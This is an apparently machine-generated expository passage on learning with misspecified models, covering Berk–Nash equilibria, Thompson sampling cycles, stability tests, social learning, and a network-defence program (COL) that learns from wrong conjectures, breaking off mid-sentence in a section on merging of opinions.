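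A myopic agent takes the safe job whenever it gives A a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. If its belief starts outside that range, it tries the venture it believes in, and the disappointing results push its belief back toward the middle. The belief may jump over the range a few times, but it eventually lands there. The agent then takes the safe job, which teaches it nothing about the ventures, so it never leaves.

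A patient agent, by contrast, keeps experimenting, because under both its conjectures one of the ventures pays 2 and a few trials will reveal which. If it weights each period's payoff at 90% of the previous one's and considers A and B equally likely, it values the safe job at 12 in total and experimenting at about 18.5. It therefore never takes the safe job. But trials of each venture keep suggesting that the other is the one that pays 2, so the agent alternates between X and Y forever and earns 0.5 per period, less than half of what the myopic agent ends up with.

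The earlier result that patience makes no difference at a resting point requires weak identification, which fails here. When the agent splits its time equally between the ventures, A and B fit the data equally well but disagree about both ventures, so another trial always seems worth making. The equal split is a generalized Berk–Nash equilibrium, since belief in A justifies X and belief in B justifies Y. It is not an ordinary one, because no single belief makes both ventures at least as attractive as the safe job.

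### Agents who sample from their beliefs

Many practical learning programs experiment in a simpler way, called Thompson sampling. In each period, the program draws one conjecture at random according to its posterior probabilities and acts as if that conjecture were true. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, classify what happens when such a program has two actions and two false conjectures that recommend different ones. If π is the current probability of A, the log odds of A to B drift by

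π × (drift under A's action) + (1 − π) × (drift under B's action)

If both actions produce data favoring the same conjecture, the program becomes certain of that one. If each conjecture's recommended action produces data in its own favor, the program becomes certain of one of them, and which one depends partly on chance. In the remaining case, which is the seller's, each conjecture's recommended action produces data against it. Dai and colleagues call this case self-defeating and prove that the posterior never converges. The posterior's probability distribution does converge, to one that covers the whole range between 0 and 1, so after many periods we can predict only how likely the program is to hold a given belief.

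For the seller's two conjectures, the drift is −32π + 8(1 − π), which is zero when π is 1/5. The belief doesn't stay at 1/5, but its long-run average must be 1/5, because otherwise the log odds would drift off in one direction. A program using Thompson sampling charges 10 with probability π, so in the long run it charges 10 one fifth of the time. Dai and colleagues place the self-defeating case outside the Berk–Nash framework, which is right for the belief, since it never settles. But the long-run shares of the two actions exactly match the mixed Berk–Nash equilibrium, because under either decision rule they have to balance the evidence for the two conjectures.

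Dai and colleagues also work out which pricing mistakes can cause a cycle. In their model, the seller has a fixed but wrong idea of how strongly sales respond to price, and two conjectures about the overall level of demand. A seller that overestimates the response eventually settles on one price, while one that underestimates it may cycle, provided the true level of demand is in an intermediate range. Sales at the high price are then below the midpoint of the two predictions, which favors the conjecture that recommends the low price, and sales at the low price are above the midpoint, which favors the other. The seller with conjectures A and B also underestimates the response. Raising the price by 1 reduces true sales by 4 units, but A predicts a reduction of 3 and B a reduction of 3.5.

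With longer lists, each conjecture's recommended action pushes the log odds in its own direction, and the overall drift is the average of these directions, weighted by the posterior. If no weighting makes the directions cancel out, the program eventually gives up at least one conjecture, and the same test then applies to the rest. Even if some weighting does, the conjectures may not all survive. Dai and colleagues prove that they do if the drift always points back toward the weighting where the directions cancel, and they give another condition that also limits the size of the noise. Under mild symmetry assumptions, such conditions become harder to satisfy as the list grows, so Dai and colleagues expect a program with many conjectures to discard most of them and end up either certain of one or cycling among a few.

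## Decide which resting point is reached: tests of stability

Behavior can settle only at a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but a learning problem may have several, and beliefs that start very close to some of them still move away. After finding the equilibria, we need to test which of them the agent can reach.

*Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) gives an example with two resting points. A firm produces 1 or 2 units each period, and a rival sees this choice and then also produces 1 or 2. Production costs nothing, and the price of a unit is 4.5 minus the total output of both. The rival produces 2 units with probability 2/3 if the firm produces 1, and with probability 1/3 if the firm produces 2. The firm wrongly thinks that the rival decides without seeing its choice. For simplicity, suppose the firm has only two conjectures: whatever it does, the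 rival produces 2 units with probability 2/3, or with probability 1/3.

| Average profit | Firm produces 1 | Firm produces 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1.83 | 2.33 |
| Conjecture 2/3 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| Conjecture 1/3 | 2.17 | 2.33 |

Each conjecture happens to be right at the output that looks best under it, so both outputs are equilibria. A firm that produces 1 unit sees its rival produce a lot and doesn't realize that the rival would cut back if the firm produced more.

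The odds of 2/3 against 1/3 double each time the rival produces 2 units and halve each time it produces 1. The firm produces 1 unit when these odds are better than even and 2 units when they are worse. At 8 to 1, the firm produces 1 unit, so the odds double with probability 2/3 and halve with probability 1/3, and the chance that they ever fall back to even is (1/2)³, or 1/8. At 1,024 to 1, that chance is about one in a thousand. The firm is then almost certain to produce 1 unit forever, which earns it about a fifth less than producing 2. The better equilibrium, where it produces 2 units, is equally hard to leave, so the firm's prior and its early luck determine where it ends up.

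### Ties rule out some equilibria

A Berk–Nash equilibrium action needs to be optimal under only one belief over the closest conjectures. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that behavior can settle on the action only if it passes a harder test, which they call uniformity. The action must be optimal for an agent that is certain of any one of the closest conjectures. (If some of them agree about the action's results, it only has to be optimal under some belief over those.)

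When conjectures are tied, beliefs swing endlessly, as they did between 0.25 and 0.75. If another action is best under one of the tied conjectures, the agent will eventually be sure enough of that conjecture to switch.

In their example, a seller can charge 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. Customers' valuations are spread evenly between 3 and 7, but the seller thinks they are spread evenly either between 0 and 8 or between 2 and 10. At a price of 5, half the customers buy. The low range predicts 3/8 and the high range predicts 5/8, so the two fit equally well. The only best price is 5 under the high range and 4 under the low range. Charging 5 is the only equilibrium, yet the seller can't stick to it. Sooner or later, a run of customers who don't buy convinces the seller of the low range, and it cuts the price to 4. Three quarters of customers buy at that price, exactly as the high range predicts, so the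 seller goes back to 5. In the long run it charges 5 nearly all the time, but it never stops returning to 4.

### The test for a stable action

An equilibrium is uniformly strict if its action is the only best reply to every belief over the closest conjectures. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to what they call uniform stability. An action is uniformly stable if an agent that starts out sure enough of the closest conjectures, however it divides its belief among them, will settle on the action with probability as close to one as we like. Both outputs in the firm's problem are uniformly stable, since each has a single closest conjecture and is the only best reply to it.

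Strictness implies stability because the action and the beliefs that support it reinforce each other. If the action is strictly best for every belief over the closest conjectures, it is still best when the agent gives the other conjectures a little probability. This holds even for a patient agent that might want to experiment, because an agent that is nearly sure of the answer expects to learn little. In Esponda and Pouzo's proof, the action's advantage in current payoff near the closest conjectures is at least some amount m, while the value of experimenting is at most m/2. So the agent takes the action, which produces data that favor the closest conjectures and keep the agent's belief in the region where the action is best. An unlucky run of data can still push the belief out of that region, but this is less likely the surer the agent is at the start.

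The converse is easier. If there is a belief over the closest conjectures to which the action is not the only best reply, then some other action is at least as good under one of these conjectures. An agent that starts out certain of that conjecture can take the other action forever.

The theorem requires finitely many actions and outcomes, but the agent can be patient and the conjecture set can be infinite. When the conjecture set is finite, an action may fail the test and still attract some beliefs. For example, suppose two actions have identical results and the agent knows it. Neither is strictly best, but an agent that always breaks ties in favor of the first will take it forever.

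### Reaching an equilibrium from any prior

Uniform stability concerns agents who already nearly believe the right conjectures. Fudenberg and colleagues call an action positively attractive if every prior that gives all the conjectures positive probability leaves some chance, however small, that the action becomes the agent's permanent choice. For example, if the firm starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 against the conjecture that supports an output, and tosses a coin whenever it is indifferent, it ends up at that output about once in 2,000 times.

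A stable equilibrium need not be attractive in this sense. In an example from Fudenberg and colleagues, a central bank can let its currency float or peg it to the dollar. A peg makes a boom more likely but exposes the currency to speculative attack. The true chance of an attack under a peg is 10%, and the bank thinks it is either 10% or 90%. Pegging is a uniformly strict equilibrium, with an average payoff of 1.15 compared with 0.5 for floating. But a bank that starts out sure enough of 90% will float, and since it learns nothing about attacks on a pegged currency while floating, it will float forever. In another of their examples, the only equilibrium is uniformly strict and still not positively attractive.

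Stability depends on how the agent thinks the results of different actions are connected. If the agent thinks, as the firm does, that its actions have no effect on the outcome, every uniformly strict equilibrium is positively attractive. Whatever the firm is doing, its rival may by chance behave for a while as it would at the other equilibrium, and the firm's belief then shifts toward that equilibrium.

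If the agent instead thinks that one action's results carry no information about another's, it will try the alternatives only if it is patient enough. But even a very patient agent may abandon the best action available. It will abandon any action after finitely many trials if one of the conjectures closest to that action's results makes the action look worse than the least the agent expects from some alternative. If the list of conjectures includes the true one, by contrast, the chance of settling on a wrong action goes to zero as patience increases.

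A third result covers problems in which higher outcomes make higher actions more appealing to the agent. In these problems, the highest and lowest actions are positively attractive if they are uniform and strict equilibria. In Fudenberg and colleagues' example, a task succeeds with probability 1/12 at no effort and 9/10 at full effort, but the agent underestimates how much effort matters and attributes the rest to its own skill. An agent that makes no effort usually fails, concludes that it has little skill, and sees no point in trying. From every prior, the agent has some chance of settling on no effort and some chance of settling on full effort.

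### A power of the odds that shrinks on average

The loop argument needs a bound on the chance that an unlucky run pushes the belief away. The bound is easy to get when the truth is on the list, because the odds of any false conjecture against the true one are a fair game, meaning that their expected value after the next observation equals their current value. This fails when every conjecture is false. Suppose a coin is fair and two conjectures put the probability of heads at 0.3 and 0.6. Each heads halves the odds of 0.3 against 0.6, and each tails multiplies them by 1.75. The average of 0.5 and 1.75 is 1.125, so the expected odds grow by 12.5% per toss. A few very lucky runs account for this growth, while in nearly every run the odds go to zero.

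*Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2023) recovers most of the classical argument by following a power of the odds instead of the odds themselves. For the odds of 0.3 against 0.6, the fourth root is multiplied by 0.841 after heads and by 1.150 after tails. These factors average 0.9955, so the fourth root shrinks on average. A quantity that is never negative and shrinks on average must converge, and it has at most a 1 in K chance of ever reaching K times its current value. A 10,000-fold rise in the odds is a tenfold rise in their fourth root, so the chance of it ever happening is at most one in ten.

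In general, conjecture A strictly "q-dominates" B, for some power q above zero, if

the average of (B(x) ÷ A(x))^q under the true law is less than 1

When the data don't depend on the agent's behavior, this ordering favors the same conjecture as the KL divergence. At q = 0 the average is 1 whatever the conjectures are, and as q rises from zero, it initially changes at a rate equal to A's divergence minus B's. If A has the smaller divergence, the average falls below 1 at first, so A q-dominates B for every small enough q. For example, 0.6 q-dominates 0.3 for any positive q up to about 0.34. Conversely, if A strictly q-dominates B for even one positive q, A has the smaller divergence.

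When beliefs affect the data, certainty in the conjecture with the smallest divergence may not be stable, because the true law and the divergences change as the belief moves. Frick and colleagues prove that certainty in A is locally stable if, for a single power q, A q-dominates every other conjecture at all beliefs close to certainty in A. Locally stable means that a belief starting close enough goes to certainty in A with a probability as near to one as we like. If instead some other conjecture q-dominates A at all those beliefs, certainty in A is unstable, and beliefs near it eventually move away. The stability result requires the same power q throughout. Frick and colleagues construct a case in which A has the smallest divergence at every belief near certainty in A, but that certainty is unstable. The log odds of the other conjectures fall on average there, but log odds have no lower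 limit, so the bound on unlucky runs doesn't apply to them.

When the list of conjectures is finite, testing stability usually takes one step. If A is strictly closer to the true distribution of the data than every other conjecture when the agent is certain of A, and that distribution changes continuously with beliefs near that point, then certainty in A is locally stable.

### Discarding conjectures one round at a time

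To show that belief goes to A from every prior, we need a stronger argument, which Frick and colleagues adapt from game theory. They discard a conjecture if some other conjecture has a smaller divergence at every belief the agent could hold. The agent's belief must eventually leave the discarded conjectures, which narrows the range of its behavior and may allow more to be discarded. If only one conjecture is left and the data change continuously with beliefs, belief converges to that conjecture from every prior with probability one.

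Suppose the overconfident worker's list contains the 51 returns 0, 0.02, 0.04, ..., 1. The best-fitting return is always between 0.5 and 0.667, so every value below 0.50 or above 0.66 fits worse than its neighbor on the inner side. The nine remaining values restrict effort to a narrower range, which leaves only 0.60 and 0.62. In the next round, 0.62 is always closer to the best-fitting return than 0.60, so the worker's belief goes to 0.62. This procedure is similar to the earlier one for ruling out actions, but it discards conjectures and does not require an account of why the agent chooses as it does.

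The same argument works for a continuous range of conjectures. Frick and colleagues apply it to a seller who can charge any price, doesn't realize that its figure for the slope of demand is wrong, and learns only the overall level. Suppose true average sales are 42 minus 4 times the price, as they were for the earlier seller who kept switching between prices of 2 and 10, but this seller thinks the slope is 3. It settles on a level of 36 and a price of 6, where it sells the 18 units it expects. Its revenue is 108, only slightly below the maximum of 110.25. By Frick and colleagues' condition, such a seller settles whenever the true slope is less than three times the slope it assumes. The earlier seller kept switching partly because it could charge only two prices, which were far apart.

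Elimination is inconclusive for the firm with two equilibria. Each of the firm's conjectures fits better than the other at some beliefs, so neither can be discarded. Both equilibria are in fact stable.

### When learning slows down

The power ordering is most useful where certainty makes an agent stop gathering information. In one of Frick and colleagues' models, an agent wants to know its own ability and can put effort into getting feedback. In a numerical version, the feedback is good with probability 0.3a + 0.2, where a is the effort, 0.3 is the agent's true ability and 0.2 is the base rate of good feedback. The agent thinks the base rate is only 0.1 and that its ability is either 0.3 or 0.8.

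| Effort | True chance of good feedback | Predicted with ability 0.3 | Predicted with ability 0.8 | Divergence of 0.3 | Divergence of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.022 | 0.130 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.037 | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | 0.203 | 0.103 | 0.108 | 0.044 | 0.038 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.044 | 0.044 |

The true ability explains the feedback better at high effort, but the false one does below an effort of about 0.42, because overestimating ability partly makes up for underestimating the base rate.

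Effort lowers the agent's payoff, and feedback is less useful the more certain the agent is, so effort falls toward zero as the agent approaches certainty in either value. At zero effort both values imply the same feedback, which makes both certainties Berk–Nash equilibria. The two values' divergences are equal at those points, so comparing them there can't show which equilibrium is stable. Near either point, effort is low but positive, and 0.8 fits the feedback better because both values predict too little good feedback and 0.8 predicts more of it than 0.3 does. So 0.8 q-dominates 0.3 for any power below 1, which makes certainty in 0.3, the true ability, unstable and certainty in 0.8 stable.

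Frick and colleagues prove that if the agent underestimates the base rate even slightly, its belief converges to the highest ability on the list, whatever its prior and true ability. The proof assumes that getting a little feedback takes so little effort that the agent keeps seeking some until it is certain. If the agent knew the base rate, it would learn its true ability. If effort carried no penalty, the agent would always make the maximum effort, and a small mistake about the base rate would do no harm.

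The theorem describes the limit, which may take a very long time to reach. If the agent thinks that the base rate is 0.199, the feedback favors the false ability only at efforts below about 0.004, and by at most three millionths of a nat per observation, so the agent could believe the truth for hundreds of thousands of observations. If some feedback always arrives without effort, the agent learns its true ability as long as its mistake is small enough. The less such feedback there is, the smaller the mistake must be.

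### Learning from other people's choices

Slow learning is common when people learn by watching one another. In Frick and colleagues' second model, people decide one after another whether to adopt a new product. Each sees all the earlier choices and has some private information about the product's safety. As the public becomes sure of a safety level, people rely less on their private information, so their choices reveal little beyond their willingness to take risks.

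If people slightly underestimate how willing others are to take risks, more people adopt the product than everyone expects, and observers infer that it is safer. The public ends up certain of the highest safety level on the list, even if the product is dangerous. If people instead underestimate how much others vary, expecting too few very cautious or very bold people, no certain belief is stable and the public belief keeps changing. The public would learn the truth if people had correct beliefs about each other.

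Frick, Iijima and Ishii had already found a similar fragility in 2020, with a different cause. In that model, everyone privately observes the choice of one random person each period, and these observations stay informative however certain people become. If people have correct beliefs about others' preferences, certainty in any state is an equilibrium. An arbitrarily small mistake in those beliefs can leave only one equilibrium, which is the same whatever the true state. This fragility occurs with a continuum of possible states but not with finitely many. The later result holds even with finitely many, so limiting the number of states does not always prevent fragility.

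Zhao (2026), in *Social Learning with Selective Sampling*, studies people who see some kinds of choices more often than others, as when a website displays purchases more often than decisions not to buy. If people know how the selection works, they can correct for it. When a site displays four fifths of purchases and one fifth of refusals, 80 displayed purchases and 20 displayed refusals suggest 100 of each. If people also know whose choices are missing, they can infer that a missing choice was more likely a refusal. Zhao proves that people eventually choose as well as if they knew the truth, provided that enough choices can be recovered in this way and private information is rich enough.

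But an arbitrarily small error about the selection can undo this result. If people think that the site displays every purchase, they treat each gap as a definite refusal, and the few purchases it omits mislead them permanently. Zhao's result means only that no single margin of error is safe for all selection rules, so any particular rule might still tolerate some error.

In other settings, small mistakes are harmless. Aislinn Bohren and Daniel Hauser proved in 2021 that people who would learn the truth with correct models also learn it with nearly correct ones, as long as their behavior keeps producing informative data. Bohren and Hauser assume a public belief, which the 2020 model lacks.

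### Choosing a test

With finitely many actions, uniform strictness is usually the easiest test. We find the closest conjectures for an action and check whether each of them strictly recommends it. The power ordering is more suitable for social learning or for a finite list of conjectures with a continuum of actions, and it is needed when information vanishes as beliefs approach certainty. The power ordering takes the agent's behavior at each belief as given, so it can't be used to check whether that behavior is optimal. If the actions keep alternating, neither test predicts how often the agent takes each one, and we have to track the share of time spent on each action, as Esponda and colleagues do.

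When beliefs are single numbers in a continuous range, a graph is often enough to test stability. The graph shows, for each belief, the conjecture closest to the data that the belief produces. An equilibrium is a point where the two are equal. It attracts nearby beliefs if the closest conjecture is lower than the belief when the belief is slightly above the equilibrium, and higher when the belief is slightly below. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025) uses this test of local stability to choose among several equilibrium beliefs about productivity, because learning reaches an unstable one with probability zero.

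### False equilibria when the truth is in the model

Neither of the two main tests applies directly when both actions and conjectures form a continuum. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) shows that learning can go quite differently in that setting, even without misspecification.

Suppose a worker's average output is α + β × effort, the true values of α and β are both 1, and effort costs half its square. The worker starts with a Gaussian prior over α and β, which rules out no pair of values, and chooses the effort that maximizes expected current payoff. That effort equals the worker's estimate of β. A worker who believes α is 1.24 and β is 0.6 chooses an effort of 0.6 and expects an output of 1.6, which is the true average at that effort. The average payoff is 1.42, below the possible 1.5. The overconfident worker on the short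 list had the same payoff, but this worker isn't committed to any view of their own ability.

With finitely many actions, a small change in belief leaves a strictly best action unchanged, so the agent learns nothing about the alternatives. Here every change in belief also changes effort, but this variation need not reveal the true slope, because the information about the slope grows with the square of the variation in effort. A small revision in belief causes a small change in effort, which yields even less information and so an even smaller revision.

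Kaji and colleagues prove that for almost every true pair of values, the worker's belief about β converges to a wrong number with probability one. If the prior is concentrated enough around a false equilibrium, the belief stays near it with a probability as close to one as we like. Workers with the same prior can become overconfident or underconfident depending only on the outcomes they see. The proof assumes that effort is a smooth function of the belief and that it responds to changes in β that the data at the current effort can't detect. Agents that aim for a fixed predicted output don't meet the second condition and may well learn the truth. Kaji and colleagues leave agents who value information for the future to a companion paper.

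An agent whose finite list of conjectures contains the true law may stop learning while it is still unsure, but it can't reach this kind of false certainty. Under the true law, the expected next odds of a false conjecture against the true one equal the current odds, even when actions shape the data, so the odds grow without limit only with probability zero. A Gaussian prior doesn't rule out false certainty, because it assigns the exact truth a probability of zero.

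## An applied case: a network defence program that learns from wrong models

Most of the agents so far have faced the same choice every period, with only their beliefs changing. A program that defends a computer network faces choices that change, because an intrusion it misses today can spread by tomorrow. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such a program, called Conjectural Online Learning (COL), whose conjectures may all be false. The paper's motivating case is NotPetya, malicious software that spread worldwide in 2017. Researchers first took it for a version of a known ransomware, so many organizations prepared for extortion. Its real purpose was destruction, and the mistake delayed an effective response.

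Automated defenses often follow rules that experts write by hand. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) describes this approach as error-prone and inefficient. The earlier papers in that thesis instead compute the defender's strategy from a model of the network, but they assume that the model is correct, whereas COL does not.

### What the defender is unsure of

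The defender has to estimate how many servers an attacker controls using only alerts from an intrusion detection system, which ordinary clients also set off. In each period it can wait or restore the servers. Restoring removes the attacker but interrupts service. In the simulations, waiting while the attacker controls s servers gives a loss of s^1.25. Restoring gives a loss of 1 if there was no intrusion and −1 if there was. With a single server and an intrusion probability of x, the expected loss in the current period is x for waiting and 1 − 2x for restoring, so restoring has the lower expected loss once x exceeds one third. The attacker tries to maximise the defender's total loss. By assumption, it has all the defender's information and also knows which servers it controls.

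The defender is uncertain about two things. The first is the number of servers the attacker controls, which changes from period to period. The program tracks it by assigning a probability to each possible number. The second is how the network and the attacker work. The program may not know certain parameters, such as the chance that an attack succeeds or the number of clients, or how many steps ahead the attacker plans. Its conjectures are about this second group of unknowns, and those about the attacker's planning come from a finite set.

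### The learning loop

In each period, the program goes through five steps.

1. It observes the latest alerts and uses Bayes' rule to update its posteriors over the parameters and over the attacker's planning horizon.
2. It draws one value of each at random, according to those posteriors.
3. It updates its estimate of how many servers the attacker controls.
4. It works out what an attacker with the drawn horizon would do.
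5. It plans a few steps ahead as if the drawn values were true, and takes the first action of the best plan.

The random draw makes this a form of Thompson sampling. The planning method, called rollout, starts from a simple rule, such as restoring the servers when the probability of an intrusion reaches 75%. The program compares possible actions over the next few steps, uses simulations to estimate the loss from following the simple rule after that, and chooses the option with the lowest estimated total loss.

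Hammar and colleagues prove that, if the drawn conjecture is true, the resulting strategy's cost is never higher than the simple rule's. They also prove that, if the conjecture predicts the next ℓ steps correctly, the distance between the strategy's cost and the lowest possible cost is at most 2γ^ℓ/(1 − γ) times the distance for the simple rule. Here γ is the weight on each period's cost relative to the weight on the previous period's cost. But most of the simulations use γ = 0.99 and look one step ahead, which gives a factor of 198. The factor falls below 1 only if the program looks at least 528 steps ahead, and computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

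### What the convergence theorem says

An agent whose actions affect its data learns from an average of KL divergences, weighted by how often it takes each action. COL's discrepancy is weighted by how often each situation comes up, where a situation is one of the program's possible estimates b. If ν(b) is the share of periods in which the program has held the estimate b, the discrepancy of a conjecture C is

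K(ν, C) = the sum over all estimates b of ν(b) × (KL divergence of C from the true law in situation b)

Mistakes about rare situations, such as an intrusion that has reached most of the network, therefore count for little.

At any time, some conjecture on the list has the smallest discrepancy for the situations the program has met so far. Hammar and colleagues prove that the posterior average of the conjectures' excess discrepancy over this minimum goes to zero with probability one. On a finite list, the posterior weight therefore goes to zero on conjectures whose discrepancy exceeds the minimum by any fixed amount. When applied to the network's parameters, the theorem requires their true values to stay constant.

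One step of the proof seems to need more than the theorem assumes. It treats the program's estimate as a complete summary of the past, so earlier alerts would add nothing to a forecast of the next one. This is true of a correctly calculated estimate, but the program calculates its estimate from conjectures that may be false.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the program's beliefs or behavior will converge, since the best fit may keep changing as the program meets new situations. The same kind of theorem holds for the seller who kept switching between prices of 2 and 10, because the seller's two conjectures fit equally well in the long run. If COL's behavior does converge, Hammar and colleagues show that the limit is a variant of Berk–Nash equilibrium in which each side plans only as far ahead as its horizon allows. Nor does the theorem guarantee that the best fit is a good one, because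 the smallest discrepancy on the list can be large.

### The evaluation

To test the program, Hammar and colleagues built a virtual replica of a company network with 64 servers and ran 10 types of attack on it. They collected about 100,000 measurements of the alerts and used them to simulate a smaller network of 10 servers. Four of their five tests used this simulation, and the fifth used the replica.

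In the first two tests, the defender's list of conjectures included the correct one. When the defender didn't know whether the attacker planned one step ahead or two, its posterior concentrated on the correct answer after 5 periods. When it didn't know whether the network had 9 or 12 clients, its posterior took 18 periods to do so. Convergence took longer when the list was longer, and the defender's costs rose with the error in its conjecture. When the number of clients changed every period, the posterior didn't converge.

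In the third test, every attack succeeded, but the defender considered only success probabilities from 0 to 0.8 in steps of 0.05, so the true value was not among its conjectures. Its posterior concentrated on the closest conjectures, as the theorem predicts. The closest value should be 0.8, since each successful attack multiplies the odds of 0.8 against 0.75 by 16/15. Even a defender that saw every attack succeed would need about 70 attacks to become 99% sure of 0.8 over 0.75, and one that sees only alerts needs more. In the fourth test, the defender was also unsure of the attacker's planning horizon. It settled on a horizon much sooner than on a success probability, probably because it had fewer horizons to consider.

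For these two tests, Hammar and colleagues report how the beliefs developed and how long they took to settle, but not how much the false conjecture raised the defender's costs. The tests therefore support the theory of where beliefs go, but they don't show how well the program defends a network when every conjecture on its list is wrong.

The fifth test compared COL with SNORT, a widely used system that detects and blocks intrusions using fixed rules. One version of SNORT blocked addresses that set off high-priority alerts, and another blocked those that set off medium-priority alerts. COL and the high-priority version blocked the least client traffic, while COL and the medium-priority version blocked the most attack traffic. All three blocked some clients and missed some attacks.

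Halfway through the test, the meaning of the alerts changed. At first, a medium-priority alert was three times as likely to come from the attacker's traffic as from a client's, and afterwards the reverse was true. This gave COL an advantage, because its list consisted of exactly these two patterns, so the truth was on the list both before and after the change. COL only had to recognize which pattern applied, while a program with fixed rules couldn't adapt. Even so, Bayesian updating responds slowly to such a change. If COL learned from one client's traffic per period, the 50 periods before the change would leave it with log odds of about 22 in favor of the old pattern, and it would need about 39 more periods to return to even odds.

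Hammar and colleagues also measured how long COL took to converge and compared it with other methods, including several based on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its strategy by trial and error.

| Method | What it converges to | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| COL, 2 possible horizons, parameters known | Berk–Nash equilibrium | 6.7 |
| COL, 8 possible horizons, parameters known | Berk–Nash equilibrium | 137 |
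| COL, horizon known, 192 parameter values | Berk–Nash equilibrium | 30 |
| COL, 4 possible horizons, 192 parameter values | Berk–Nash equilibrium | 195 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) against a fixed attacker | Best response to that attacker | 9.2 |
| Reinforcement learning by self-play (NFSP) | Approximate Nash equilibrium | about 919 |
| Fictitious play | Approximate Nash equilibrium | about 4,800 |
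| Each side repeatedly learning a best response | – | did not converge |

With the last method, the two sides kept cycling between strategies and the defender's costs fluctuated, whereas COL's costs were much steadier. COL also converged faster than the other methods that face an adapting attacker. But Hammar and colleagues say a direct comparison isn't feasible, because the methods are designed to find different kinds of equilibrium and make different assumptions about what each side knows and can compute. A Nash equilibrium requires full best responses, while COL's requires only the best plan for a limited horizon. The convergence times are also averages over only three runs.

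### Equilibrium when the state changes

COL's equilibrium builds on *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2021). In a Markov decision process, the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. A Berk–Nash equilibrium here specifies the share of time spent in each combination of state and action. It still requires optimal actions and a belief in the closest conjectures, and these shares must also stay the same as the state changes.

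One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is an agent who repeats a task. High effort always succeeds, and low effort is more likely to succeed after a success than after a failure. Suppose success pays 1, high effort costs 0.4, and low effort succeeds with probability 0.8 after a success and 0.2 after a failure. The best policy is to use high effort only after a failure, which earns 0.77 per period on average. But the agent thinks low effort has the same chance of success in every period.

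If this agent rarely uses high effort, failures follow one another and low effort looks bad. If it uses high effort often, low effort mostly follows successes and looks good. In equilibrium the agent uses high effort one sixth of the time, whatever happened before. Low effort then succeeds 60% of the time, so the two efforts look equally good. The mistaken agent earns only 0.6, while the best policy uses high effort just as often but always when it's needed.

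Esponda and Pouzo prove that with a finite list, an equilibrium still exists as long as no conjecture rules out something that can happen. But when the state changes, the result that behavior can settle only at an equilibrium needs another condition besides weak identification. One such condition is that the closest conjectures agree about every state and action. Another is that the agent's intended behavior converges and the agent keeps visiting every state.

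In their counterexample, the true model is among the agent's conjectures. An agent can stay where it is or try a two-step gamble, in which the first step succeeds with probability θ and the second with probability 1 − θ. The agent knows that θ is either 0 or 1, so both steps can never succeed. A Bayesian agent knows that if the first step succeeds, the second must fail, and it may stay put forever. But the definition of equilibrium holds the agent's belief fixed. If that belief gives each value of θ a probability of one half, the gamble seems to have a one in four chance of succeeding, and if the prize is large enough, staying put is not an equilibrium. COL would avoid this mistake because it plans with one drawn conjecture at a time, and neither value of θ allows both steps to succeed.

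### Computing the equilibria

Zhu and Han (2026), in *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria*, offer two ways to find such equilibria. If the analyst knows the true law and has a finite list of conjectures, the first amounts to checking each one. The analyst finds the best policy under a conjecture, calculates how often that policy leads to each state and action under the true law, and checks whether any other conjecture fits better at those frequencies. If none does, the conjecture and its policy form an equilibrium. The published conditions omit the requirement that the policy be optimal, so the analyst has to add it. This method looks only for equilibria in which the agent is certain of one conjecture, so it would find none for the seller with two prices, whose only equilibrium needs a belief divided between two conjectures.

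The second method learns from experience. In each round the program picks a conjecture at random, follows the best policy under it, and measures how badly that conjecture fits the resulting data. Conjectures that fit badly become less likely to be picked. Zhu and Han add a small reward for randomizing between actions so that each conjecture has only one best policy.

The conjecture with the smallest discrepancy under its own policy need not give a Berk–Nash equilibrium, although the paper states that it does. Bayes' rule compares all the conjectures on the same data, whereas this method tests each one on data from its own policy. For the seller, the best price under conjecture A is 10, where A has a discrepancy of 32, and the best price under B is 2, where B has a discrepancy of 8. The method would therefore select B and keep the price at 2. But A fits the sales at that price perfectly, so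 a Bayesian seller would switch to A. In this case the seller earns more with the method's choice, 68 per period instead of 58.4.

This problem couldn't arise in Zhu and Han's own test. They gave the program four conjectures, each a mixture of the true law and random noise, with noise levels from 5% to 45%, so the least noisy conjecture was the closest to the true law whatever the program did. By the end of 1,500 rounds, the program was choosing it about 82% of the time.

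Zhu and Han also let the list change during learning. The program starts with a few widely spaced conjectures and periodically discards those whose measured discrepancy is too far above the smallest. It adds a finer grid of new conjectures around the promising ones it has not yet measured precisely, which saves computation compared with using a fine grid everywhere. But the published rule also discards any conjecture already measured precisely, which could include the best one. In a test with noise levels between 0 and 50%, the search quickly concentrated near zero. Zero was the true noise level, so the program was refining its list toward a correct conjecture.

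## Predict whether two agents will agree: merging of opinions

Two agents who see the same data may weight their conjectures differently or have different conjectures. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that the agents' forecasts of all future data converge, under a condition that agents with the same finite list of conjectures always meet. This is called merging of opinions. But the theorem holds under the agents' own laws, and when every conjecture is false, an event to which both agents gave probability zero can occur. We then have to go back to the KL divergences to predict whether the agents will agree.

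### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Suppose Ann and Ben watch the same coin. Ann's own law is P and Ben's is Q, so P and Q are the probabilities that each of them gives, before the first toss, to everything the coin might ever do. Ben's law is absolutely continuous with respect to Ann's, written Q ≪ P, if

P(E) = 0 implies Q(E) = 0, for every event E

Ben rules out everything that Ann rules out. This applies even to events that only an endless run of tosses could settle, such as the share of heads converging to 0.6.

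After n tosses, let dₙ be the largest difference between the probabilities that Ann and Ben give to any future event. It is 0 if their forecasts are identical, and 1 if one of them is certain of something that the other considers impossible. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, states the theorem in this form:

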